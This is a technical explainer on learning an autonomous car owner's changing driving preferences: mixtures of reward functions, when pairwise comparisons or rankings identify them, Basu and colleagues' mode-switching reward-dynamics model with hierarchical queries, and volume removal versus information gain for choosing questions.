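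The theorem by Zhang and colleagues also does not directly cover a robot's reward function. It lets every item have any score in each component, whereas a linear reward computes the scores of all trajectories from a few weights. With many trajectories, the scores that a linear reward can produce are a set of measure zero among all possible scores, so the theorem does not rule out that every linear mixture is an exception.

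With two modes, the exact pooled rates would usually reveal both modes and their shares. As the feature difference between a pair of videos is scaled up and down, the probability of choosing A in each mode follows an S-shaped curve through 0.5. The curve is steeper for a stronger preference and slopes downwards if the person prefers B. The pooled rate is a weighted sum of the two curves, and no combination of S-curves can reproduce one with a different steepness, so only one pair of curves and shares fits the exact rates. The exception is when the curves are equally steep and slope in opposite directions. They then partly cancel and leave only the difference between the shares, which was 0.6 in the 80:20 example.

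So if feature differences can vary smoothly in every direction, pairwise answers determine two linear reward functions unless the two are exact opposites or one has all its weights at zero. Neither exception applies to the patient and hurried drivers from the earlier sections, because they dislike the same things to different degrees.

That is reassuring in theory, but a real program has a limited number of answers, and cases close to an exact failure are almost as bad. Suppose the impatient driver's reward difference is −1.2 instead of −1.5, with equal time in each mode. The pooled rate is then 0.52. Distinguishing that from a coin flip by two standard errors takes about 1,700 answers, and identifying the two modes that produced it takes many more.

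The result also depends on there being exactly two modes. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study preferences that vary continuously, with the values of all the options following a joint normal distribution. They prove that with three or more options, every setting of this model has the same pairwise probabilities as infinitely many others, so pairwise data can never identify the right one. Choices among three options can show whether someone who likes one option more than usual also tends to like another more than usual, but pairwise choices cannot. A driver whose impatience rises gradually might be closer to this model than to one with two modes.

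### A test with language models

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well a program can learn mixtures from data. The study gave each artificial text response a separate score for each group of raters, then trained a small language model to sort rankings by the group that had produced them. The number of groups ranged from two to four, and the length of the rankings from two to eight. With pairwise comparisons, the sorting was no better than random guessing for three or four groups, but with longer rankings the program recovered the groups.

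Li and colleagues say this confirms Zhao and colleagues' condition, but sorting individual answers is harder than finding the parameters. Even a program that knew the calm and impatient drivers' weights exactly could attribute a single answer to the right mode only 82% of the time, and less often when the options were closely matched. Poor sorting therefore doesn't prove that the parameters are unrecoverable, though the experiment does show that a single answer gives little information about which mode produced it.

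The same study used pairwise comparisons from simulated people with 12 demographic profiles. Three existing methods that fit mixtures of pairwise models predicted held-out preferences with 50% to 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary single model reached 58%. Splitting about 1,900 comparisons between 12 components gave worse predictions than ignoring the differences between people.

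The new method reached 76%. It lengthens each ranking by generating extra responses with a language model and assuming, without asking the raters, that they belong below the ones people had compared. In a separate check on another dataset, trained ranking models scored over 81% of such responses lower. The driving equivalent would be to generate extra manoeuvres automatically and assume that the owner likes them less than the two in the video. That would be risky for a driver whose tastes change, since a manoeuvre that looks poor to a calm person may be what an impatient one wants.

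### Asking for longer rankings

The more reliable remedy is to have people rank more options themselves. A ranking is a series of choices, and the model treats them all as coming from the same mode. If a driver ranks three ways of closing the gap above three ways of giving way, the program can infer with fair confidence that the driver was impatient when answering, and it can use the order within each group of three to refine the impatient weights.

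Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that a mixture of two models can be identified without full rankings. For example, people can rank their top three options, or some can rank their top two while others compare pairs. Asking only for favourites also works if the questions include sets of two, three and four options. Under a linear reward, Chidambaram and colleagues need only one favourite out of three from each person. They rely on an earlier theorem from econometrics, which requires the features of the options to vary enough.

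Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, applied the idea to robots. A multimodal reward in their sense is a set of reward functions with a share for each. One of their motivating examples is a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. Their program shows a person K trajectories at a time and asks for a full ranking. It keeps a Bayesian belief over all the weights and shares. For M reward functions, they require

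M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. This condition, also from Zhao and colleagues, guarantees identifiability except on a set of measure zero. By this formula, two reward functions need six trajectories (K = 6), although the separate result for two components allows four. Eight trajectories are enough for up to six reward functions.

In simulations with 100 pairs of artificial experts, each pair ranked six trajectories 15 times. The error in the weights fell steadily when the program fitted two reward functions. A program that fitted only one did not improve with more rankings, and it did worst when the two experts' weights were far apart.

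Myers and colleagues then ran two studies with people. In the first, 24 participants ranked clips of a simulated spacecraft. Before each ranking, they were told to favour either a soft landing (with probability 0.6) or staying in the air as long as possible (with probability 0.4). The program received the rankings but not the instructions. In the second, 26 people worked in pairs, ranking videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf held fruit but was full, the top shelf was for cooked meals, and the bottom shelf had plenty of room but was for toys. The program received no information about which member of the pair had given each ranking.

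The studies mainly compared two ways of choosing the questions. Using the sets of six predicted to be most informative, instead of random sets, reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% in the spacecraft task and about 10% in the banana task. The studies show that people can supply enough rankings for the method to work, but they did not test rankings against pairwise comparisons. They also did not require anyone's mood to change, since the two modes came from instructions or from different people. The method requires the number of modes in advance, though Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and seeing which fits.

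Ranking six clips also takes time, and a driver who has just been cut off may calm down before finishing. If so, the ranking mixes the two modes it was supposed to separate.

### Linking one answer to the next

Another way to get several choices from the same mode is to keep the questions pairwise but record which answers came one after the other. Take the driver who is calm half the time, and suppose their mode lasts for at least two questions. They choose A both times with probability

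½ × 0.82² + ½ × 0.18² ≈ 0.35

An indifferent person answers A both times with probability 0.25. Including the cases where both answers are B, the driver's two answers match 70% of the time and the indifferent person's match 50% of the time. About 25 pairs of answers are enough to separate these rates by two standard errors, but no number of unlinked answers would be enough to tell the two people apart.

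Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give the general rule for repeated answers from the same person. If A is scored as +1 and B as −1, the covariance between the two answers equals the variance of the average answer across types of people, or here across modes. The calm driver's average answer is 0.82 − 0.18 ≈ 0.64 and the impatient driver's is −0.64, so the variance is about 0.40. For a person whose answers vary only by chance, the covariance is zero.

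Linked answers also distinguish the two drivers whom single comparisons could not. The driver who is calm 80% of the time and otherwise impatient chooses A twice in a row with probability 0.54. The one who is calm 60% of the time and otherwise flips coins does so with probability 0.50. A driver with a static reward and the same pooled rate of 0.69 would do so with probability 0.48. Because these differences are small, the program would need more data than in the 50:50 case.

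Two answers to one question still give only two numbers, the pooled rate and the rate of matching. The two modes have three unknowns, since we need the probability of A in each mode and the share of time in one of them. Estimating all three requires longer chains or questions about different scenes. Chierichetti and colleagues describe an earlier method by Oh and Shah that takes several comparisons known to come from the same component, using some for clues about which component it was and the others to estimate its scores.

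Answers may also match because a person remembers their last answer and repeats it to be consistent, rather than because of a mode. This would also push the rate above 0.25. Showing different videos with similar feature differences would make this less likely. Saravanan and colleagues point out that someone who is forced to choose may also have no preference. Letting people say so can distinguish this from ordinary noise, which repeating the question cannot do.

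The advantage shrinks if the mode changes between questions. If there is a 25% chance that the driver switches mode before the second answer, the probability of choosing A twice falls from 0.35 to 0.30. If the chance is 50%, the probability is back to 0.25, because the first answer then gives no information about the mode behind the second.

### Which mode is in force

Suppose one of these remedies works perfectly, and the program learns the calm weights, the impatient weights and the equal shares. At the next cut-in, the car still has to choose between A and B. Without information about the driver's current mode, the expected reward difference is ½ × 1.5 − ½ × 1.5 = 0, the same as under the static reward.

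A mixture describes how often each mode occurs, but not when. It would fit a driver who becomes impatient after every rude merge and one who is impatient on a random half of days equally well. These frequencies also may not hold outside the study. If the driver answered the questions during a week of empty roads, the program might learn that they are calm 80% of the time, which would poorly predict their mood in rush-hour traffic.

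Linked answers help a little, since a recent choice of B suggests that the driver is impatient now. But the car can't tell from these answers alone that a recent event is likely to change the driver's mode. To predict that, the program has to learn a switching rule, which Basu and colleagues add to the two sets of weights.

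## Modelling the preferences and the rule for switching between them

Basu and colleagues divide driving into segments of a few seconds. The person stays in one mode throughout a segment and chooses as in the static case, but with that mode's weights. What happens in a segment affects the person's mode in the next one.

With k modes, the model has four ingredients:

| Ingredient | What it does | Where it comes from |
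|---|---|---|
| Reward weights wⱼ, one set per mode | Score a trajectory for someone in mode j, as wⱼ·φ(ξ) | Learned from the person |
| Mode-utility weights βⱼ, one set per mode | Score mode j after trajectory ξ, as βⱼ·φ(ξ) | Learned from the person |
| Prior transition matrix G | Gives the chance Gᵢⱼ of moving from mode i to mode j when recent events favour no mode | Chosen by the designer |
| Starting distribution | Gives the chance of each mode in the opening segment | Calculated from G |

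"Reward dynamics" means the pair (w, β), which differs from person to person.

### The switching rule

Suppose the person was in mode i during a segment with trajectory ξ. The probability that they are in mode j during the next segment is

P(j | i, ξ) = (1/Z) × [exp(βⱼ·φ(ξ)) / Σₗ exp(βₗ·φ(ξ))] × Gᵢⱼ

The part in square brackets turns the mode scores into shares that add up to one, just as the choice rule does for trajectories. G then adjusts these shares for the mode the person is leaving, and Z rescales the results so they add up to one again. If all modes have the same score, the person switches with the probabilities in G.

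Basu and colleagues give three examples of G. If every entry is 1/k, all changes are equally likely in advance, which suits modes without a natural order. If G is the identity matrix, the person never changes mode. If only the entries on and next to the diagonal are above zero, the person can only stay in the same mode or move to a neighbouring one, which suits an ordered set such as defensive, neutral and offensive.

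### An example with two modes

This illustration uses invented numbers. The driver gives way with probability 0.82 when calm and 0.18 when impatient, as in the previous section. Every entry of G is ½, and the scores of the two modes differ by

calm score − impatient score = 1.5 − 2.5 × (1 if another car has just cut in, otherwise 0)

Only the difference between the two scores matters, because adding the same amount to both would cancel out. Basu and colleagues therefore learn β₁ − β₂ instead of two separate vectors. They can't do the same with w, because the choices in each mode depend on that mode's own weights.

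With this G, the probability of being calm is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 after an uneventful stretch and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 after a cut-in. The probability of giving way at the next cut-in is then

- after an uneventful stretch: 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70
- after a cut-in: 0.27 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.18 ≈ 0.35

The car can now act on what has just happened. If it weights the reward difference in each mode by that mode's probability, the expected reward for giving way is 0.95 higher than for the alternative after an uneventful stretch, but 0.69 lower after a cut-in. A mixture with fixed mode probabilities would give the same difference in both cases.

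The five features in the 2019 study include neither a constant nor a marker for cut-ins. The alignment feature could serve as the constant, since it stays close to 1 while a car drives straight. A cut-in affects the features only indirectly, through closeness or the speed H loses by braking.

The person's own choices also affect their mode, because the switching rule scores the trajectory they chose. Suppose the difference in mode scores is 1.5 − 10 × the speed feature. Braking had a speed feature of 0.16 in the earlier example, so the driver who gave way is calm in the next segment with probability σ(−0.1) ≈ 0.48, compared with 0.82 for the driver who kept their speed and closed the gap. This matches what Basu and colleagues suggest, that the sudden braking is what frustrates the driver. It also means that a car can change its owner's mode by how it drives.

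### An example with three ordered modes

Suppose a driver can be calm, neutral or aggressive, and the designer rules out jumping straight from calm to aggressive. The numbers below are again invented. The driver is calm when another car merges rudely:

| | Calm | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of G for a calm driver | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mode scores after the merge, as shares | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
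| Product | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 |

The merge favours the aggressive mode, but the driver can't enter it yet. If a second rude merge follows, a driver who has become neutral can turn aggressive. Let the row of G be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for a neutral driver and (0, 0.3, 0.7) for an aggressive one. The probability of being aggressive is then 0 after one rude merge, 0.12 after two and 0.24 after three. The full model can therefore represent frustration that builds up, because the intermediate mode carries information about earlier events.

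However, a zero in G can stop a severe provocation from having any effect. Suppose a much worse provocation produces shares of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. The calm driver's probabilities are then 0.70, 0.30 and 0, as if nothing had happened, because the rule compares only the modes that the driver can reach. For a calm driver to react to a severe provocation, β has to favour neutral over calm as well as aggressive over both.

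### The starting mode

The person's starting mode is unknown, so Basu and colleagues take the starting probabilities from the stationary distribution of G, which is the share of time the person would spend in each mode in the long run if G alone governed the changes. For the three-mode example, this is 2/7 calm, 3/7 neutral and 2/7 aggressive. They prefer this to equal probabilities because some modes may be hard to enter from anywhere, which makes a person unlikely to start in them.

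The identity matrix has no unique stationary distribution, because it leaves any shares unchanged. In that case, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019), a doctoral dissertation that covers the same model, suggests equal shares as one option.

The stationary distribution of G does not account for how often different events happen on the road. In the two-mode example it is 50:50, but if one segment in ten contains a cut-in, the driver is calm about 76% of the time. Ecologists often take a related shortcut when they model animal behaviour with hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and affects what an observer sees. They estimate how common each state is at, say, a given temperature by calculating the stationary distribution as if the temperature never changed. *Inference on state occupancy in covariate-driven hidden Markov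 models* (Vienken, Koslik and Langrock, 2025) shows that this can be badly wrong when conditions change quickly, because the present state also depends on earlier conditions.

Running the switching rule through a long stretch of typical traffic would give a better starting distribution for the reward dynamics. This would require the mode-utility weights β, which the program has yet to learn, so it would have to recalculate the distribution for each candidate β.

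### Why a driver would switch

The name "mode-utility function" comes from a story about why people change modes. Basu and colleagues imagine a calm driver who has just been cut off. The driver thinks that if they had been driving aggressively, they would have left too small a gap for the other car to enter. They then become aggressive because they expect to do better that way. The rule is probabilistic because the driver might also stay calm.

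The formula scores each mode using the features of what happened. It has no term for what would have happened if the driver had been in another mode, so it doesn't include this comparison. It would fit equally well if being cut off made people angry without any thought about the gap. It could also fit someone who becomes more careful after every cut-in, because the model doesn't fix the signs of β. In effect, the rule is a logistic regression that predicts the next mode from recent events. It is flexible, but even a very good fit would not be evidence that drivers make this comparison.

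The mode utilities need their own weights. If β equalled w, drivers would judge each mode by its reward function. Braking to let the other car in scored −1.2 under the patient driver's weights and −1.8 under the hurried driver's, so a driver who could switch between these two modes, with a uniform G, would be patient after braking with probability 0.65. Drivers would tend to calm down after being cut off, because patient drivers mind the lost time less, but the model is supposed to explain the opposite reaction.

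### Events that affect everyone alike

The switching rule is easier to interpret as odds. For two modes j and l that the person can reach from mode i,

ln(P(j) / P(l)) = (βⱼ − βₗ)·φ(ξ) + ln(Gᵢⱼ / Gᵢₗ)

The events of the last segment affect only the first term, and the mode the person is leaving affects only the second. An event therefore shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever mode the person was in. But a near-crash might calm an aggressive driver and unsettle a calm one. The model can't represent both effects, because the near-crash has to favour the same mode in both drivers.

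Hidden Markov models usually allow for this. In the standard formula that Vienken and colleagues give, each pair of old and new states has its own weights for the outside conditions. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) uses this more general form to model people learning a movement task with touch cues.

However, the standard formula needs more weights. With three modes and five features, it has six possible changes of mode and so 30 weights on the features, compared with 10 for reward dynamics. The motor-learning model used data from only five participants, and its fitting procedure penalised large weights to prevent overfitting. Vienken and colleagues also point out that such models quickly become tedious to interpret. Since a person can answer only a limited number of questions about driving videos, the simpler rule seems a reasonable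 place to start, though it is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Known, linear features

The model uses one list of features both to judge driving and to explain moods, but a list that works well for judging driving may be poor at explaining moods. Basu mentions that sudden congestion or a change in other cars' courtesy might change someone's mode. The dissertation lists the same kinds of feature as the 2019 study, plus one for keeping to the right lane and one for driving in reverse. Only the distance feature takes other cars into account directly. If H ends up half a unit behind another car, that feature has the same value whether the other car squeezed in or H drove up too close.

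A designer could add separate features for the switching rule without changing the learning method, but each added feature means another weight to learn for every mode after the first.

Basu and colleagues also assume that both kinds of score are linear in the features. With two modes, more closeness therefore always shifts the driver toward the same mode, other things being equal. The model can't represent someone who gets angry when a car cuts in at a moderate distance but becomes cautious after a near-crash. A third mode would solve this, because the score of a cautious mode could start lower than that of an angry mode and rise more steeply with closeness. Bıyık restates the model with general functions of the features in place of both weighted sums, so the model doesn't depend on linearity. A more flexible function could capture the driver's reaction with only two modes, but would usually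 have more unknown parameters.

### Constant modes within a segment

Holding the mode constant for a few seconds keeps the model simple, but it means that a designer who changes the segment length has to change G too. Suppose that, under G, the person has a 90% chance of staying in the same mode from one segment to the next. If events favour neither mode, the average spell in one mode lasts ten segments, which is 50 seconds with five-second segments and 100 seconds with ten-second ones.

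Longer segments also dilute brief events, at least if the features are averages, as in Bıyık's formulas. If closeness is 0.47 for one second and 0.05 the rest of the time, it averages 0.13 over five seconds and 0.09 over ten. A frightening second would then affect the driver's mode less only because the segment was longer.

For comparison questions, the assumption means that watching option A cannot change the mode in which the person judges option B. This is doubtful if option A shows another car barging in, because the person might start the first video calm and the second annoyed. Showing the two videos in random order would stop this from consistently favouring one option, but the answer could still reflect a mixture of two modes.

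### A fixed number of modes

The designer also chooses the number of modes, k, in advance. With five features, two modes need ten reward weights and five switching weights, and each further mode adds ten more weights. Basu notes that nobody has proved that this kind of data can identify the model with more modes.

A program with a calm and an impatient mode has nothing in between, so it has to treat a slightly irritated driver as someone who is sometimes fully calm and sometimes fully impatient. This can give the right average for one question and still be wrong for others. The program learns two unnamed sets of weights, so a researcher who calls one of them "impatient" is interpreting the numbers.

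### How the implemented version forgets

Basu and colleagues simplify the rule before using it. They let the designer say only whether each change is possible, without saying how likely it is. Every entry in a row of G is then either zero or the same positive number, which removes the need for Z. They also set k = 2 and allow every change, so that all four entries of G are ½. The switching rule becomes

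P(j | i, ξ) = exp(βⱼ·φ(ξ)) / (exp(β₁·φ(ξ)) + exp(β₂·φ(ξ)))

Basu points out that the simplified formula does not depend on the starting mode, i. The next mode therefore depends on what has just happened, but not on the mode the person was in at the time. By the same algebra, once we know the preceding trajectory, the mode in every later segment is independent of all earlier modes.

Let π(ξ) be the probability of mode 1 after trajectory ξ, and let d be the difference between the features of the two options in the next question. Then

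P(A) = π(ξ) σ(w₁·d) + (1 − π(ξ)) σ(w₂·d)

This is the mixture from the previous section, except that its shares now depend on the segment just before the question instead of being constant.

A query in the 2019 study has an opening video followed by two questions. The probability of the two answers is a sum over the four combinations of modes, but with the simplified rule it splits into a product:

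P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁ | opening video) × P(a₂ | trajectory chosen in the first question)

The first answer affects the second only by determining which trajectory the second question continues. It provides no further evidence about the person's mood, so the program loses the advantage that linked answers have when a mode lasts from one question to the next.

The model can still learn from how answers vary with events. The driver in the two-mode example gives way 70% of the time after an uneventful stretch and 35% after a cut-in, while an indifferent person would give way half the time after either. This resembles the fixed reward with a longer memory described earlier, with a memory of one segment and some randomness.

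The loss of memory comes as much from the restriction on G as from the particular values that Basu and colleagues chose. If there are two modes and a person can either stay in or leave each one, every entry of G must be positive. The restriction then makes the two entries in each row equal, so all of them are ½. Modes that tend to last but can still change need unequal entries, such as 0.9 for staying and 0.1 for switching. This would add little computation, because Z would then be a sum of only two terms. It would be harder to decide, before seeing any data, how persistent a mode should be.

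### Grudges and frustration that builds up

The two columns below show what persistence would add. Both use the mode scores from the two-mode example and start with a calm driver. In one, every entry of G is ½, and in the other, G has 0.9 for staying in a mode and 0.1 for leaving it. The figures are illustrative.

| What has just happened | Probability of being calm, uniform G | Probability of being calm, persistent G |
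|---|---|---|
| First cut-in | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Second cut-in in a row | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Third cut-in in a row | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| One quiet segment | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Another quiet segment | 0.82 | 0.74 |

With the uniform G, the third cut-in has no more effect than the first, and the effect of all three disappears after a few quiet seconds. With the persistent G, the effects of the cut-ins add up and the driver takes time to recover. The persistent driver reacts less to the first cut-in only because the example uses the same β in both cases. Fitting the model to real answers could produce larger switching weights that compensate for this.

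Research on driving anger usually allows for some carry-over. Danaf, Abou-Zeid and Kaysi (2014), in *Modeling anger and aggressive driving behavior in a dynamic choice–latent variable model*, treat anger as a continuous quantity:

anger now = constant + b × previous anger + effects of current events + effect of the driver's general tendency to anger + chance

If b were 0.5 and each frustrating event added 1, three events in a row would raise anger from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. A quiet period would then reduce it to about 0.9, leaving the driver nearly as angry as after the first event. In driving-simulator data from Beirut, Danaf and colleagues found that anger in the previous period significantly affected anger in the current one. Their model also fitted better than one in which events affected driving directly. That improvement could come partly from treating anger as a hidden quantity,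 so the effect of previous anger is more direct evidence for memory.

*Situational Triggers of Road Rage*, a conference abstract about a study of real-world driving, assumes that frustrations lead to an aggressive act once they exceed a person's emotional threshold. Under this assumption, tailgating is more likely to be aggressive after a series of red lights and annoying manoeuvres. The implemented version of reward dynamics would use only the last of these events.

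*An Investigation of Measuring Driver Anger with Electromyography*, by Saikalis, Cliburn and colleagues, offers weaker support. Its eleven participants rated their anger at 6.2 out of 7 on average after a simulated drive with twelve frustrating events, and at 4.7 after a drive without them. The researchers suspect that the events compounded over time. But they asked for ratings only after each drive, so the ratings can't show whether anger built up or whether the last few events alone would have caused the same anger.

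A persistent mode is not enough to represent a grudge against one particular car. The full model has a single mode for the person, which applies to everyone they meet, and the distance feature doesn't record whose car is nearby. To represent a driver who shuts out the car that cut in earlier but lets others merge, the designer would need a feature that identifies that car. The feature would also have to appear in the reward, because the driver's weights would otherwise apply equally to all cars.

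Even a persistent G could have shown little benefit in the 2019 study, because each query contained only two answered questions and Basu and colleagues assumed that the opening video reset the person's mode. Capturing frustration that takes three cut-ins to build up would need a longer chain.

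## Learning the model from linked questions

The switching weights β relate a person's mode to what has just happened to them. If a program asks about isolated pairs of videos, it doesn't record the events beforehand, so the probability of an answer doesn't depend on β. The program therefore can't learn how the person reacts to other drivers from these answers, however many it collects.

Showing rude drivers in the videos doesn't help by itself. If the person chooses to brake for a car that cuts in, the braking may annoy them, but the next question starts on a different stretch of road, unrelated to that choice. A program could still treat the next answer as affected by the previous question, but the person watched two versions of the previous scene, with H reacting differently in each, and neither leads into the new one.

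### How a hierarchical query works

A hierarchical query joins the questions into one continuous drive. The version that Basu and colleagues tested has three parts:

1. The person watches an opening video and gives no answer. For instance, a car forces its way in front of H.
2. They compare two videos that both start where the opening ended. Another car tries to force its way in, and H either gives way or closes the gap.
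3. They compare two more videos, which both start where the option they chose ended.

The program can now relate the first answer to the opening video and the second answer to the option the person chose. The general definition allows any number of comparisons in the chain.

The scene in the last comparison depends on the earlier answer. If H gave way, it is now behind two cars that pushed in, and if H closed the gap, it is behind only one. The program therefore needs a version of the last comparison for each possible answer. This brings the total to seven videos, and the person watches five of them.

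The switching rule uses only the option the person chose, although they also watched the one they rejected. A near-crash in the rejected video might affect their mood just as much. Replaying the chosen video before the next comparison might help, but it would make the query longer.

### The probability of two answers

To update its belief, the program needs the probability of the two answers, a₁ and a₂, for any candidate w and β. It never sees the person's modes, so it adds up the probabilities of all the modes they could have been in:

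P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(m₀) × P(m₁ | m₀, opening) × P(a₁ | m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁, chosen option) × P(a₂ | m₂)

Here m₀, m₁ and m₂ are the modes during the opening, the first comparison and the second comparison. The switching rule gives the probabilities of m₁ and m₂, and the choice rule gives the probabilities of the answers. With two modes, the sum has eight terms. In the implemented version, every entry of G is ½, so the starting mode makes no difference and four terms remain.

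Take the driver from the two-mode example, who gives way with probability 0.82 when calm and 0.18 when impatient. This driver is calm with probability 0.27 after a cut-in and 0.82 after a segment without one. The opening shows a cut-in. Suppose the driver then closes the gap, which keeps the next car out, and gives way in the second comparison. The four terms are:

| Mode in the first comparison | Mode in the second comparison | Probability of these modes and answers |
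|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.27 × 0.18 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.033 |
| Calm | Impatient | 0.27 × 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.002 |
| Impatient | Calm | 0.73 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.400 |
| Impatient | Impatient | 0.73 × 0.82 × 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.020 |

They add up to about 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.12 for giving way twice, 0.23 for giving way and then closing the gap, and 0.19 for closing it twice.

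Another driver has the same two modes but is calm half the time whatever other cars do. For this driver, all four pairs of answers have probability 0.25. If the program initially assigns equal probability to the two drivers, and someone closes the gap and then gives way, the probability that this person is the reactive driver rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) ≈ 0.64.

The opening can also distinguish between some drivers who look the same in isolated pairs, such as one who is sometimes impatient and one who sometimes flips a coin. A rude enough opening can make the impatient driver close the gap most of the time, while the coin-flipper never closes it more than half the time.

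A uniform G leaves no memory beyond the preceding video, so two shorter queries would be as informative as one hierarchical query with the same scenes. Each shorter query would have an opening and one comparison. The hierarchical query needs one fewer video because the option chosen in the first comparison also serves as the opening for the second.

But the chain can mislead the program if a person's mood lasts longer than the model allows. Suppose someone is calm on half of days and impatient on the rest, and other cars don't affect them. Their second answer matches their first 70% of the time. A uniform G rules out a lasting mood, so the program may infer that closing a gap makes this person impatient and giving way makes them calm. The first comparison doesn't have this problem if the program picks the openings at random, because the person's mood then doesn't affect which opening they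 see. A persistent G would also help.

### Interchangeable modes

The modes have no fixed labels. If we swap the two sets of reward weights and also swap the two sets of switching weights, every answer keeps the same probability. Statisticians call this label switching.

Inconsistent mode numbering causes trouble when the program averages over its belief. Suppose half of its samples list the patient weights (−4, −5) as mode 1 and the hurried weights (−2, −10) as mode 2, and the other half list them the other way round. The average is then (−3, −7.5) for both modes, which describes a driver with only one mode even though every sample correctly describes a driver with two.

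Basu and colleagues therefore require the first entry of β to be larger for mode 1 than for mode 2, and so on for any further modes. This rules out one of the two labellings. With two modes, the program learns the difference β₁ − β₂, so the first entry of this difference must be positive.

The rule works badly if the first feature has little to do with the person's mood. The true entry is then close to zero, and its sign is hard to infer from the answers. Whenever the sign would have come out negative, the program has to swap the modes, which also reverses all the other switching weights, so the belief again contains both labellings. Basu reports in the dissertation that the switching weights converged slowly in the simulations because the team could not fully prevent label switching. Ordering the modes by a feature that clearly affects moods might work better, but the designer would have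 to know which feature that is.

### Drawing samples from the belief

With five features and two modes, each candidate consists of 15 numbers, so the program can't list every possibility. It starts from a uniform belief over all candidates that satisfy the ordering rule and a limit on the length of the weight vectors, which Bıyık sets at 1. The limit matters because the 2019 choice rule has no rationality coefficient. If the features of two options differ by a vector of length 1, the probability that a person picks the better option is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73 under the model. The designer can raise this maximum by scaling up the features.

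For a static reward, sampling from the belief is fairly easy because the belief is log-concave: its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak. The new belief can have several peaks, because adding up the probabilities of different modes does not preserve log-concavity. Two very different candidates may each fit the answers well while the candidate halfway between them fits them badly.

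Basu and colleagues therefore use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the beliefs in two candidates. In its simplest form, it starts from some candidate and proposes a small random change to its numbers. It accepts the change if the new candidate is more probable. If the new candidate is a third as probable, for example, it accepts with probability one third and otherwise keeps the current candidate. After many steps, it has visited each region in proportion to the belief there. But it can take a very long time to cross from one peak to another, so a short run may miss a good explanation completely.

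### Choosing the next query

Most random queries are not very informative, so Basu and colleagues have the program choose. They generate 10,000 hierarchical queries in advance, and before each question the program does the following:

1. It draws a set of samples of (w, β) from its current belief.
2. For every query in the database, it computes the probabilities of the four possible pairs of answers under each sample.
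3. It averages these over the samples, which gives a predicted probability p(a) for each pair of answers a.
4. It asks the query with the highest expected "volume removed".

To see what this volume is, suppose the person gives the answers a. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each candidate by the probability of a under that candidate. Before rescaling, the beliefs no longer add up to 1 but to p(a). The missing amount, 1 − p(a), is the volume removed. The program expects the answers a with probability p(a), so the expected volume is

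Σ p(a) × (1 − p(a)) = 1 − Σ p(a)²

The sums run over the four pairs of answers. The score is highest when all four are equally likely, which gives 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75. This seems sensible, because the program learns little from an answer it could have predicted.

### A query that scores best and teaches nothing

Suppose that each comparison pairs a video with itself. The person can only guess, so each pair of answers has probability 0.25 and the query gets the highest possible score. But the probability is 0.25 under every candidate w and β, so the answers don't change the belief.

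Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved this flaw for single questions with any number of options. Their proof averages the squared probabilities, whereas the program squares the averages, but the conclusion holds either way. They suggest that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search usually stops at another good query before finding the useless one.

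A database of random queries is unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but near-duplicates score almost as well. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that must learn how fast its owner likes to merge. If it knows only that the answer lies between 20 and 30 miles per hour, it might ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1. The question splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell the two videos apart. The paper lists the 2019 work on reward dynamics among the methods whose questions are too hard for people.

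*Asking Easy Questions* proposes choosing the query with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = H(answers) − average of H(answers | w, β)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer known in advance has an entropy of 0. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the person's weights, which comes from the person finding the choice difficult. A good question is therefore one the person can answer easily but the program can't predict.

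The earlier cut-in query shows how the two scores can disagree. The program believes equally in the reactive driver and the driver whose mode has nothing to do with other cars:

| Query | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a cut-in, then two choices between giving way and closing the gap | 0.735 | 0.04 bits |
| Any opening, then two choices between identical videos | 0.750 | 0 bits |

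Volume removal picks the identical videos, although only the cut-in query could help to distinguish the drivers.

### Tests of information gain

Information gain takes about as much computing as volume removal. In simulations of four robot tasks, each with 100 random reward functions, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain learned the weights faster in every task. They then tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from information gain.

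These tests assumed a static reward. The closest evidence for several modes comes from Bıyık's thesis, which reports simulations of the ranking method described earlier. In the spacecraft task, volume removal did worse than choosing questions at random, and information gain needed about 60% fewer rankings than volume removal to predict rankings equally well. Myers and colleagues explain that volume removal favors sets of similar trajectories because the program is very unsure how the person will rank them, but the person is just as unsure. In those simulations, however, recent events did not affect which reward applied.

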